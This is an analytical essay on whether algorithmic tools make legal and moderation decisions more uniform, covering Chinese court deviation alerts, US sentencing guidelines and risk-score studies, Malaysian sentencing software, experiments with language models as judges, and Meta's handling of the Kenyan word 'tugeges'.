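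The evidence for regional disparity is weaker than this language suggests. Jiang and Sun found that legally relevant factors, such as the seriousness of the crimes, explained most of the difference between regions, and that judges' discretion had a limited effect. They also found that judges in richer areas treated the same sum of money more leniently, a pattern similar to that of the provincial theft thresholds. *Sentencing equilibrium in rape cases*, a study of 15,142 offenders across China, reported negligible differences in sentencing.

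Individual judges do differ in how they sentence. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained between 5 and 11 per cent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' practice, but a few departed from it markedly, some of them for several offences. Wu recommends concentrating on those few. A court could identify them by reviewing each judge's record over many cases, instead of questioning every judge about every unusual draft. This review might miss judges who are harsh on some offenders and lenient with others, because their average would look normal.

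Officials are also concerned about local protectionism, and there is good evidence of it. In *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied a reform that moved control of local courts' money and staff from local to provincial governments. Local defendants then won 7.3 per cent less often against plaintiffs from elsewhere. The reform worked by changing whom judges depended on. A deviation alert would probably have done little, because it would treat a whole city's habit of favouring local firms as normal.

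The argument from corruption is more persuasive. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes how court leaders used to approve judgments before they took effect, in a secretive process that encouraged bribery and interference. Reforms that began in 2014 took this power away and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions. Leaders then complained that decisions were becoming less consistent and that they were losing control of sensitive cases. The reforms still let them supervise four types of case, including any that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one.

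Software can make such supervision harder to abuse. In the city of Yibin, a platform picks out these cases and sends them to a court leader, who must choose a response from a fixed list. The platform records the leader's choice or failure to respond. A judge who took a bribe for a light sentence would have to explain the sentence, and if a leader used the platform to pressure her, there would be a record. But Papagianneas cites research showing that leaders often avoided recording their interventions. His sources are mainly reports by the courts that built the platforms, and he makes no claim about how the systems changed judges' behaviour. Even according to the report from Jiangxi province, some local courts hardly used its platform.

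Supervision also serves political ends. Papagianneas and Junius (2023) argue in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* that official Chinese legal thought assumes a single common good, which the Communist Party identifies, and so leaves no room for legitimate conflicts of values. Someone who accepts that view will tend to see even a permitted weighing of values as a deviation. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, Fan Chuanming warns that consistency with policy may replace coherence of principle. Dworkin would object for the same reason, since judges can all follow the same policy without any principle connecting their decisions.

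Other Chinese scholars consider some differences legitimate. In *刑事案件"同案同判"的理性审视*, Zhou Shaohua (2020) distinguishes unreasonable differences from reasonable ones, which keep punishment proportionate and make the outcome more just in the individual case.

### Has sentencing become more consistent?

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares how much sentences for similar cases varied before and after a court adopted deviation alerts. Existing research covers other effects, such as how judges work with the software and how quickly they finish cases.

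Luo combined fieldwork with an analysis of documents. He quotes a provincial high court describing the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Judges in one Jiangsu court said a system for drafting judgments offered them "multiple-choice justice". Luo concludes that alerts discourage nuanced reasoning and that judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to justify it. Fieldwork is good for discovering such habits, but his summary doesn't say how many judges or courts he studied, so it's hard to tell how common they are.

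Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, studied Shanghai's 206 System, which recommends sentences to prosecutors and judges. In their summary for the European Chinese Law Research Hub, they report that judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Cases with AI support took 23 per cent less time. The data came from Shanghai's prosecution service. The summary does not include the number of cases or any adjustment for differences between the two groups.

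Prosecutors may have used the system more often in simple cases. Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 per cent in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI. If 86 per cent of the AI-supported cases were simple, judges would accept 75.8 per cent of the recommendations in those cases. If 52 per cent of the other cases were simple, judges would accept 65.6 per cent of the recommendations in them. These are the figures Wu and Lin report, but in this example the software had no effect. Simple cases also take less time, so a higher share of them could help explain why the AI-supported cases finished sooner.

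Anchoring could also raise acceptance. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, as Shanghai's prosecutors did with the system's figure. The judge then sees the prosecutor's recommendation and may consult the same system. If the software suggests four years to both, their agreement is weak evidence that four years is right. In 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases, defendants plead guilty in return for lenient treatment, and by law judges should generally follow the prosecutor's recommendation in these cases.

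The recommendations may still have improved. A prosecutor who can look up many past cases might propose fewer sentences far outside the normal range, and judges would then be right to accept more proposals. To test this, researchers could ask experienced judges to sentence a sample of the same cases without seeing any recommendation. This would still measure only agreement, but with judges whom the software had not influenced.

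The Shenzhen court's AI system covers 85 procedures, and courts in dozens more cities are due to adopt it. Each judge in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before, as Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That is roughly three cases per working day. A judge with that workload has little time to justify an unusual sentence in writing, so even a mild requirement to explain could push her towards the predicted sentence.

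Studies with stronger designs have so far addressed different questions. *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025) compared Chinese courts before and after they introduced automatic transcription, and found that trials became more efficient. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first got an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and only general training, and the third got only general training. A district with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The main outcomes did not include how much judges differed from one another, but the experiment shows that a national court system can test software by random assignment.

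Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI decision aids, mostly risk scores, and concludes that these aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Chinese alerts might have more influence, because judges who ignore a risk score usually don't have to explain themselves to the people who manage their careers.

A good study of alerts would check which differences in sentencing they removed. Researchers could give judges two theft files, identical except that one victim was a hospital patient, which Chinese law treats as more serious. If the alerts removed only arbitrary differences, judges who used them would agree more closely on the sentence for each theft but would still punish the two thefts differently. If the sentences for the two thefts moved closer together, the alerts would also be removing legitimate variation. A score such as the Legal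 Inconsistency Coefficient would not distinguish these results.

Some alerts could also narrow the range of sentences over time without anyone intending it. Imagine ten sentences for similar thefts of 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 10 months. The average is six months and the standard deviation is about 2.05. A tool that flags anything more than one and a half standard deviations from the average flags the sentences of two and ten months. Suppose the judges change them to three and nine, just inside the limits. When the tool updates its figures, the standard deviation falls to about 1.67, so three and nine months now set off alerts too. The judges change them again to four and eight, and the alerts stop. Sentences that ranged from two to ten months now range from four to eight, although the law has not changed. A fixed threshold like Jiangsu's avoids this problem.

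### Kazakhstan, France and India

Kazakhstan's Digital Judicial Analytics system resembles the Chinese tools but seems to put less pressure on judges. Mergaliyev dates its full operation to December 2023, while the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026) says that judges have used it since 2022. The courts converted more than 15 million decisions into a form that software can read. The system flags anomalies and predicts the outcomes of civil cases. Judges can also see what happened to similar decisions on appeal, which helps them avoid relying on one that a higher court has overturned. Mergaliyev describes no duty to explain an anomaly to a superior.

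He also describes software that drafts decisions where the law leaves judges little or no discretion. To stop a debtor from leaving the country, for example, a court need only check that the debt exceeds a set amount and that the debtor received proper notice. Because the law doesn't let judges weigh anything else in such a case, uniformity is easy to defend, provided the records are correct.

A separate Kazakh tool suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases. According to the Oxford Institute, officials credit it with a 20 per cent fall in prosecutors' appeals against sentences between 2020 and 2024. Prosecutors usually appeal because they think a sentence is too lenient, so the fall could reflect more accurate sentences or just harsher ones. Figures for defendants' appeals would help show which explanation is right.

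France instead banned the profiling of named judges in 2019, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban, which the Constitutional Council upheld, also covers court clerks but does not prevent comparisons between whole courts.

The ban keeps such profiles from the public, whereas Chinese platforms give court leaders detailed information about the judges they manage. A superior who can affect a judge's career may influence her without saying anything. In *被敞视的法官*, an article about digital supervision, Fan compares Chinese judges to inmates of a panopticon, a prison where guards can always see the inmates. Fan thinks this visibility encourages judges to follow proper procedure but also pushes them towards a merely formal uniformity.

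India's 2026 draft regulations for AI in courts start from "human primacy and judicial independence", as Schwartz reports, and require AI to assist judges without replacing their judgment. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, also said in March 2026 that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). This principle is sensible, but it may not be enough, because a court can follow it fully and still penalize judges for disagreeing with the software.

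### When good advice narrows the choice

Schwartz's "discretion flattening" can happen even if nobody supervises the judge and the software makes no mistakes. Suppose Judge Lind asks an AI system to analyse the case of Nadia, the young woman who broke into the pharmacy. It sets out the law, describes the eleven other burglaries, mentions the treatment programme and concludes that a year in prison is the better-supported sentence. Every statement is true and the sentence is lawful. But the conclusion depends on giving deterrence more weight than rehabilitation, which the law does not require.

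Judge Lind might read the analysis and not notice that she had a choice, which Schwartz calls flattening the *perception* of discretion. Or she might know that she could make a treatment order but start from the prison sentence and ask only whether there was a strong enough reason to depart from it. Schwartz calls this flattening the *exercise* of discretion. Either way, she makes and signs the final decision, so requiring a human to decide would not reveal the problem.

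Schwartz argues that AI advice differs from a persuasive lawyer or a clerk's memo because people tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm, as experiments published in 2019 found. She also cites three recent experiments, again on people in general, in which access to AI improved answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but raised people's confidence even after bad advice. A judge also knows that a lawyer is arguing for one side and will normally hear from the other, whereas an AI analysis can look neutral even though it has already weighed the competing considerations.

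### What courts can change

Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an opinion before they consult the AI. The software could enforce this by hiding its prediction until the judge has entered a provisional sentence and a short reason. Prosecutors should do the same, because otherwise the system's figure could still reach the judge through their recommendations. Busy judges might enter a rough number just to unlock the prediction. Even so, the court would have a record of how often judges changed their minds and in which direction, which researchers currently lack. The rule would be cheap to test, and courts could introduce it at different times to compare the results.

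Showing a range of past sentences would also help. Cai Xilei (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案*, describes sentencing information systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and several other countries. These systems let judges look up the most similar past cases, read their facts and see how the sentences were distributed. In a case like Nadia's, a range is much better than an average. If half of similar offenders got a year in prison and half got a treatment order with no prison time, the average is six months in prison, which nobody received. The range shows that judges have chosen both options. It can still mislead if judges have neglected a lawful option, so the display should include the legal limits and distinguish figures set by law from those drawn from past practice.

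Neither change will help much if judges expect trouble for departing from the prediction. Courts could require judges to explain large departures briefly in the judgment, where the parties and an appeal court can read the reason, instead of reporting it to their managers. They could also exclude the number of alerts from performance reviews. Some judges would then write stock phrases, and a few would use the freedom to hide prejudice. Occasional reviews of judges' decisions by people outside their court could catch both problems without making judges seek permission for each unusual sentence.

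Defence lawyers also need access. Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers cannot use the 206 System or challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that prosecutors are using it. Prosecutors may show a defendant the system's prediction of three to five years and offer the lower end for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers in China have commercial software that analyses past cases, but it doesn't show why the prosecutor's system produced those figures. If they could see the comparison cases, they might discover that most of those offenders had previous convictions while their client had none. A judge could then account for the unrecorded difference before passing sentence. Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets, but a court could disclose the comparison cases and the facts the system used without publishing its code.

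## Have sentencing guidelines, risk scores and AI judges made decisions more uniform?

The United States tried to make sentences uniform by formula decades before any Chinese court had deviation alerts. Many of its federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so researchers have measured the results much better there than in China.

### A table with 258 boxes

Until 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and appeal courts had hardly any power to change it. In an early noise audit, published in 1974, researchers sent the same case files to fifty judges in the New York region. In one case the harshest judge chose twenty years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Liberals supported it because they wanted equal treatment, and conservatives partly because they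 thought many judges were too lenient.

The act created the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in November 1987. A judge gives the offence a level and puts the offender in a category based on his criminal record. The level and category determine which of the 258 boxes in a table applies, and each box contains a narrow range, such as 100 to 125 months. At first a judge could sentence outside the range only if the case had features that the Commission had not adequately considered, or if the prosecutor asked for a shorter sentence because the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else.

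In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) tested whether sentencing guidelines made judges more alike. If a courthouse assigns cases at random, each judge should get about the same mix of serious and minor ones. Unrecorded differences between cases largely cancel out, so a lasting gap between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. The expected gap between two judges fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87 to 3.9 months in 1988–93. It fell more sharply as a share of the average sentence, from about 17 per cent to about 11 per cent, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

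So the judge's identity probably mattered less than before, but the guidelines may not be the only reason. Congress had introduced long mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and judges decided about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 without using the guidelines. In the most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges and left out 1988, the gap fell only from about 17 to 13 per cent, a change that chance could explain.

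Anderson and colleagues also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time people spent in prison. Before 1987, parole officials decided when most prisoners left, using a similar table of their own, and may already have evened out many of the differences between judges. The Sentencing Reform Act abolished parole, so differences in time served may have shrunk less than differences in sentences, or not at all.

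A comparison of averages also captures only level noise. It misses pattern noise, where judges disagree about particular offenders.

### When the table became advice

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. In December 2007, the Court required appeal courts to defer more to sentences outside the guideline range (*Gall*) and allowed judges to depart from the range simply because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy (*Kimbrough*).

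Crystal Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, looked at what judges did with this freedom. She estimated how many extra months a defendant received from a judge who was one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average:

| Period | All prison sentences | Cases without a mandatory minimum charge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
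| May 2003 to January 2005, with stricter review of departures | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| After *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, to September 2009 | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Disparities doubled between the first period and the last. Yang concludes that this happened after the guidelines became advisory, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines still bound judges and a new law had just required appeal courts to review departures more strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum charge, the gap at the end was almost the same as just before *Booker*.

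Her figures on departures support her conclusion better. The rate at which judges went below the range on their own initiative varied least between judges in the same courthouse during the strict period before *Booker*, and most after *Gall*. Judges clearly used the new freedom to different degrees, but its effect on sentence length is less certain.

The differences kept growing after Yang's data end. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) examined 143,589 sentences by 413 judges in 30 cities and measured how far each judge's sentences were, on average, above or below the bottom of the guideline range. According to the Commission's summary (2019), the gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points in the first years after *Booker*, 23.7 points after *Gall* and 27.6 points from 2011 to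 2017. For an offender whose range starts at 50 months, a gap of 27.6 points is about 14 months. These gaps depend on the two most extreme judges in each city, but the standard deviation also grew, from 5.8 to 8.3.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2020) examined 340,188 cases of fraud, drug trafficking, firearms offences and illegal re-entry to the country. It found that differences between districts also grew after *Gall* for all four kinds of offence, and that some districts were consistently harsher than others. The Commission had rewritten some guidelines that judges thought too severe. Sentences in different districts became more alike after it did this for illegal re-entry, but they continued to diverge after it reduced the recommended sentences for drug trafficking.

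These figures don't show that sentencing became worse after *Booker*. Law360 quotes a comment on the Commission's 30-city work that most of the disparity has come from judges "aspiring to be more lenient" than guidelines that are too severe.

If that is right, *Booker* illustrates an argument by the philosopher Jesper Ryberg. Some people object to disparity because they think each offender should get the punishment his crime deserves. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Ryberg argues that they should not always want judges to be more uniform. Suppose two offenders each deserve 40 months, but a mandatory guideline gives both 60. Once the guideline is only advisory, one judge stays at 60 and the other gives 40. The gap between the sentences has grown from zero to 20 months, but only one offender now serves more time than he deserves.

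Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake, as Harris does for co-defendants, can reply that the first man now has a new grievance. He may, but it would be strange to remedy it by adding 20 months to the other man's sentence. Ryberg worries mainly about software that learns from past sentences, because accurately predicting mistaken sentences would only spread the mistake.

### Choices that moved to prosecutors

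The guidelines restricted judges but not prosecutors or undercover agents, whose choices also affect sentences. If one prosecutor charges a defendant with an offence that carries a ten-year minimum and another would have chosen a charge with no minimum, the judge can no longer correct for the difference. In drug cases, the sentence depends heavily on the quantity of drugs, and Anderson and colleagues point out that an undercover agent often decides how much to buy or sell. Prosecutors also decide whether to request a shorter sentence in return for a defendant's help. In 1994, judges shortened sentences on this ground in 8.5 per cent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 per cent in eastern Pennsylvania.

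Rehavi and Starr (2015), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, followed people from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 per cent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Prosecutors' initial choice of charges explained most of the gap, especially their decisions to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence.

The same two researchers explain in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) why many studies miss this. Studies usually compare each sentence with the one the guidelines recommend. Suppose the police arrest two men for selling the same amount of the same drug. A prosecutor charges one with an offence that carries a five-year minimum and the other with a lesser offence for which the guidelines recommend two years. If the judge follows the recommendation in both cases, such a study finds no disparity,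 even though one man serves three years longer than the other.

Prosecutors may also react to judges. In the published version of her article, Yang (2014) reports that they seemed to bring mandatory minimum charges selectively, depending on the judge, which they could do by replacing the original charges once they knew who had the case. Some of the gap between judges in Yang's first column may therefore come from prosecutors trying to limit the choices of judges they expected to be lenient.

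This evidence shows that prosecutors have a large influence on sentences. It does not show how much that influence grew when the guidelines took effect, because Rehavi and Starr did not compare the periods before and after 1987. Any software that checks sentences will miss this influence if it treats the charge as a fact about the crime, because it will compare the two drug sellers with different groups and find both sentences normal.

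### The same score and different judges

A risk score leaves the decision to the judge but gives every judge the same estimate of how likely a person is to commit a new crime or miss a court date. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac counted at least 28 states that used such scores in sentencing. The American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018) quotes their summary of reformers' hopes that the tools would standardise decisions and keep only the riskiest people locked up.

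In 2011, Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail, the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial. Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges released only a slightly larger share of defendants and gradually returned to their old habits.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of recommendations from that of risk scores, which such reforms usually introduce together. Kentucky's judges already had access to risk scores before the law. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation against money bail, which a defendant must pay before leaving jail, for anyone with a score below 14. Albright compared how decisions changed for people below the cut-off and for people above it, who got no recommendation. Judges had previously set no money bail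 for about 31 per cent of all defendants. The recommendation raised the rate for those below the cut-off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

Some judges may have ignored the scores until the law changed, so part of the effect may have come from the scores themselves. Albright estimates that judges considered the risk level in about 81 per cent of cases before then. Adjusting for the other cases reduces the effect for people just below the cut-off from 7.6 points to 6.2.

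The same recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail.

Most of this new gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed for judges responding differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants, and judges in both spare 30 per cent of them from money bail, with no difference by race. Black defendants number 50 in the first county and 300 in the second. After the law, the first county's judges raise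 their rate to 50 per cent and the second county's raise theirs to 35, and none of them considers race. Because most of the Black defendants are in the second county, only 37 per cent of Black defendants across both counties now avoid money bail, compared with about 44 per cent of white defendants. Before the law, there was no gap between the counties or the racial groups.

Albright does not publish a single figure for the spread between Kentucky's judges, so it is unclear whether the spread grew or shrank overall. It did not disappear, since the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, using 2018 data, still describes dramatic differences between counties in how many people judges release before trial.

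It's also hard to call the Kentucky judges' overrides either errors or informed choices. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright argues that it influenced judges by protecting them from some of the blame if a defendant committed a violent crime after release, since a judge who followed it could share that blame with the legislature that wrote it. She suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have felt less protected. If so, some judges followed the recommendation and others ignored it for reasons that had little to do with the defendant.

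Sentencing guidelines can have a similar effect even when the recommended sentence is miscalculated. Albright describes a study of such errors by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in which recommendations that were too high or too low still changed the sentences judges gave.

### Young offenders in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes such as fraud, theft and drug offences, so that judges could keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

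Judges departed from the risk scores partly because of age. Young people get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges regularly gave them shorter sentences than the scores suggested. Stevenson and Doleac think this reflects a long tradition of leniency toward young people, who are seen as less to blame for what they do. Someone who looked only at predictions would count these sentences as mistakes, but a judge has to consider blame as well as danger. On that reading, many of the overrides were legitimate, and a tool that eliminated them would have made sentences more uniform by punishing young people more harshly because of their age.

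Not every override can have been of this kind. Albright cites the same study as evidence that judges may be more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who have the same score, which youth would not explain. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes to it. In Virginia, two offenders with the same score could get different sentences because one judge trusted the score and the other did not. The law allowed judges that choice, but the difference in sentences would be hard to explain to the offenders.

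### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Kentucky and Virginia, researchers had to work out what judges would have done without the reforms. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. Staff calculated a risk score for every arrested person, based mainly on age and criminal history, but the judge saw it before setting bail only in randomly selected cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed the first 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

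Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Existing racial differences hardly changed. There were some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which would have widened the gap between the sexes, but Imai and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. Because the trial randomized cases, not judges, it does not show whether judges' decisions would become more alike if all of them used the score.

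The trial also gives the best evidence on whether judges were wrong to override the score. A later analysis by some of the same researchers, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, measured how well decisions separated people who would commit a new offence or miss court from people who would not. Showing the judge the score did not significantly improve accuracy, and following the score alone would have reduced it. At least some of the disagreements must therefore have come from something the judge knew and the score left out. Generalising from one county would be risky, because the judge there may have been unusually good at predicting or the score unusually crude.

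### Recommended sentences in Sabah and Sarawak

Malaysia went further than risk scores by using software that recommends sentences. In February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began using it in drug possession and rape cases. A company owned by the Sarawak government trained the software on the two states' cases from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the data.

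The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, examined some of the early cases. Reuters reported in 2022 that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. Some judges chose a shorter sentence because of mitigating factors, and others chose a longer one because they thought the recommended one was too weak a deterrent. If these reasons were genuine, the judges were using their legal discretion as intended.

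Software can make sentences more uniform even when judges rarely agree with its recommendations. Suppose two judges would have given 8 and 20 months for the same offence, and the software recommends 12. If they move to 10 and 15, both have rejected the recommendation, but the gap between them has shrunk from 12 months to 5. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to know what sentences the judges would have given without the software.

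Hamid Ismail, the lawyer for the first man a magistrate sentenced with the software's help, objected that Malaysia's criminal procedure code did not provide for such a tool. He also argued that using it violated his client's constitutional rights to liberty and to equality before the law. Officials answered that the recommendation was only a guide.

The objection about legal authority is weaker if judges really can ignore the recommendation, since they also consult textbooks and lists of past sentences that no statute mentions. The objection about equality is more interesting, because drug possession and rape are crimes under national law, but at first judges used the software only in these two states. The software had learned only from those states' cases, so it might also preserve a regional practice that nobody had authorised, as can happen with any local comparison group.

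### Language models on the bench

Large language models can write entire judgments, so researchers have begun to test them with experiments designed for human judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a series of these experiments by the legal scholar Eric Posner and his collaborators. They distinguish a *formalist* judge, who follows legal rules strictly, from a *realist* one, who also responds to considerations such as fairness and sympathy.

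Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the file varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. The human judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done before it. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

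In a follow-up published in 2026, Posner and Saran asked the newer GPT-5 which state's law should apply in a dispute over a car accident. Some versions of the case came under a clear rule and others under a more flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the federal judges in the original experiment had done so only about half the time. The judges seemed to do better with the rule than with the standard, though the difference could have been chance.

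These results are impressive for the models, and later models may well do better. The results are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because only about eight judges saw each version in the war crimes experiment. A flexible standard may also allow more than one reasonable answer, in which case the researchers marked some permitted choices as errors.

Whether a model should ignore sympathy depends on the task. If an appeal depends on a point of law, the defendant's likeability is irrelevant, and a judge swayed by it creates an arbitrary difference between cases. But a judge sentencing a young addict is supposed to consider remorse, illness and the chance of recovery. A model that ignored these would treat offenders the same despite legally relevant differences between them. Neither experiment asked the model to choose a sentence, so neither shows how it would handle Nadia's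 case.

Other researchers found models much less consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 hard questions from real cases, each with two parties and arguments on both sides. They asked a model the identical question several times, with settings chosen to make its answers as repeatable as possible. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes changed their answers about which party should win.

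This does not contradict Posner and Saran. The law settled the answer in their car accident case, whereas many of these 500 disputes were close enough for human courts to struggle with. A model's consistency, like a person's, can depend on how clear the law is. But a litigant who lost a close case would not know that running the model a second time might have reversed the result.

### Repeatable, correct and acceptable

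Engineers can remove most of this instability. Suppose a model favours the tenant in a rent dispute in 70 per cent of its runs and the landlord in the rest. Two runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time. If the court runs the model 21 times and takes the majority answer, the tenant will win about 97 per cent of the time. The result is now highly repeatable, but repeating the runs has not made the tenant's case any stronger. If the landlord is in the right, a single run gives the correct result 30 per cent of the time, while the majority vote gives it only about 3 per cent of the time.

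Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, examine a different gap, between how consistently a system behaves and how willing people are to accept it. Among the surveys they collected from other researchers, one found that 79 per cent of lawyers used language models, mostly for routine tasks such as legal research, while another found that 96 per cent of professionals thought letting AI represent a client in court would go too far. Zhang and Xu argue that consistency helps with tasks that have clear rules and checkable results but becomes a liability when a decision depends on weighing values.

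The idea is plausible, but their evidence for the second half is weak. For judicial decisions, they cite a trust figure of 35 per cent, but their own table labels this as trust in the judicial system, and people may distrust courts for reasons unrelated to AI. For sentencing, they cite a rate of over 17 per cent at which legal research tools invent or misstate information. Those tools did not recommend sentences, and an error rate measures accuracy, not consistency or acceptance. They also cite a more relevant experiment, in which 1,800 participants preferred judges who relied on their own expertise over judges who used AI.

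Public acceptance is also a poor test by itself, because the public might welcome a system that is harsh on an unpopular minority or reject one that is fairer than existing courts. A better question is whether people have good reason to reject an AI judge whose decisions are as good as a human's.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that a legal decision has to rest on a reason that could justify it, and that systems that work by correlation cannot provide one, however good their predictions become. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses only statistical patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster can honestly answer only that certain words tend to follow certain other words. That explains how the ruling came about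 but does not try to justify it. Such an answer would be acceptable for an economist's forecast, which only has to be accurate.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the less absolute argument that words written by a person or a computer need "something more" to be a legitimate interpretation of the law, and that supporters of language models have not yet explained what that is.

A supporter could answer that a model does give Tom a reason, since its judgment will cite the contract and the relevant law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that these words are only more output, not the basis of the decision. But the same doubt applies to human judges, who may write down a factor that did not influence them, as Poppleton and colleagues warn. An appeal court cannot observe a judge's thinking either, so it reads her reasons and checks whether they support the result. It could do the same with a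 model's reasons.

This reply works best where the law settles the answer, because anyone can then check the reasons against it. The law doesn't settle Nadia's case, so a model could write an excellent argument for prison in one run and an equally good one for treatment in the next, and an appeal court would find nothing wrong with either. A court could require the model to keep to its first answer, but somebody would still have to decide which argument it should apply to every offender like Nadia.

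## What happens to local norms when platforms moderate by one standard?

Courts may never let a model choose between prison and treatment for every offender like Nadia, but social media companies already make choices on that scale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies one set of rules on hateful speech to billions of people who don't share a language or agree on what is insulting.

### From a written rule to a removed comment

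Local meaning can get lost at any step in applying a platform's written policy to a post. People label example posts as breaking the policy or not. Engineers then use those labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, or they put the policy into a prompt and ask a large language model whether a post breaks it. Software or a moderator removes the post or leaves it up, and the user can appeal.

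In February 2025, a Facebook user commented that a statement by Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, was intended for "tugeges", by which the user meant Gachagua's supporters. Gachagua is Kikuyu, a member of the country's largest ethnic group. Meta's policy bans slurs, and the company enforces it using lists of words for different markets. It had added "tugeges" to its Swahili list in January 2024 because it considered the word an insult to Kikuyu people's intelligence. Its software detected the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account. The user appealed, and a moderator upheld the removal.

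The case then went to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* reports that many Kenyans use the word for anyone who votes out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. When the Board asked about the listing, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment, five months after the user posted it.

The Board found Meta's rule against slurs clear and its aim legitimate. The error arose when Meta turned the rule into a list of words, which doesn't capture what speakers mean by them. Human review on appeal didn't correct the error because the second moderator followed the same guidance. A deviation alert could have made the problem worse. If a moderator in Nairobi had left similar comments up, the alert would have flagged her decisions as inconsistent with past removals.

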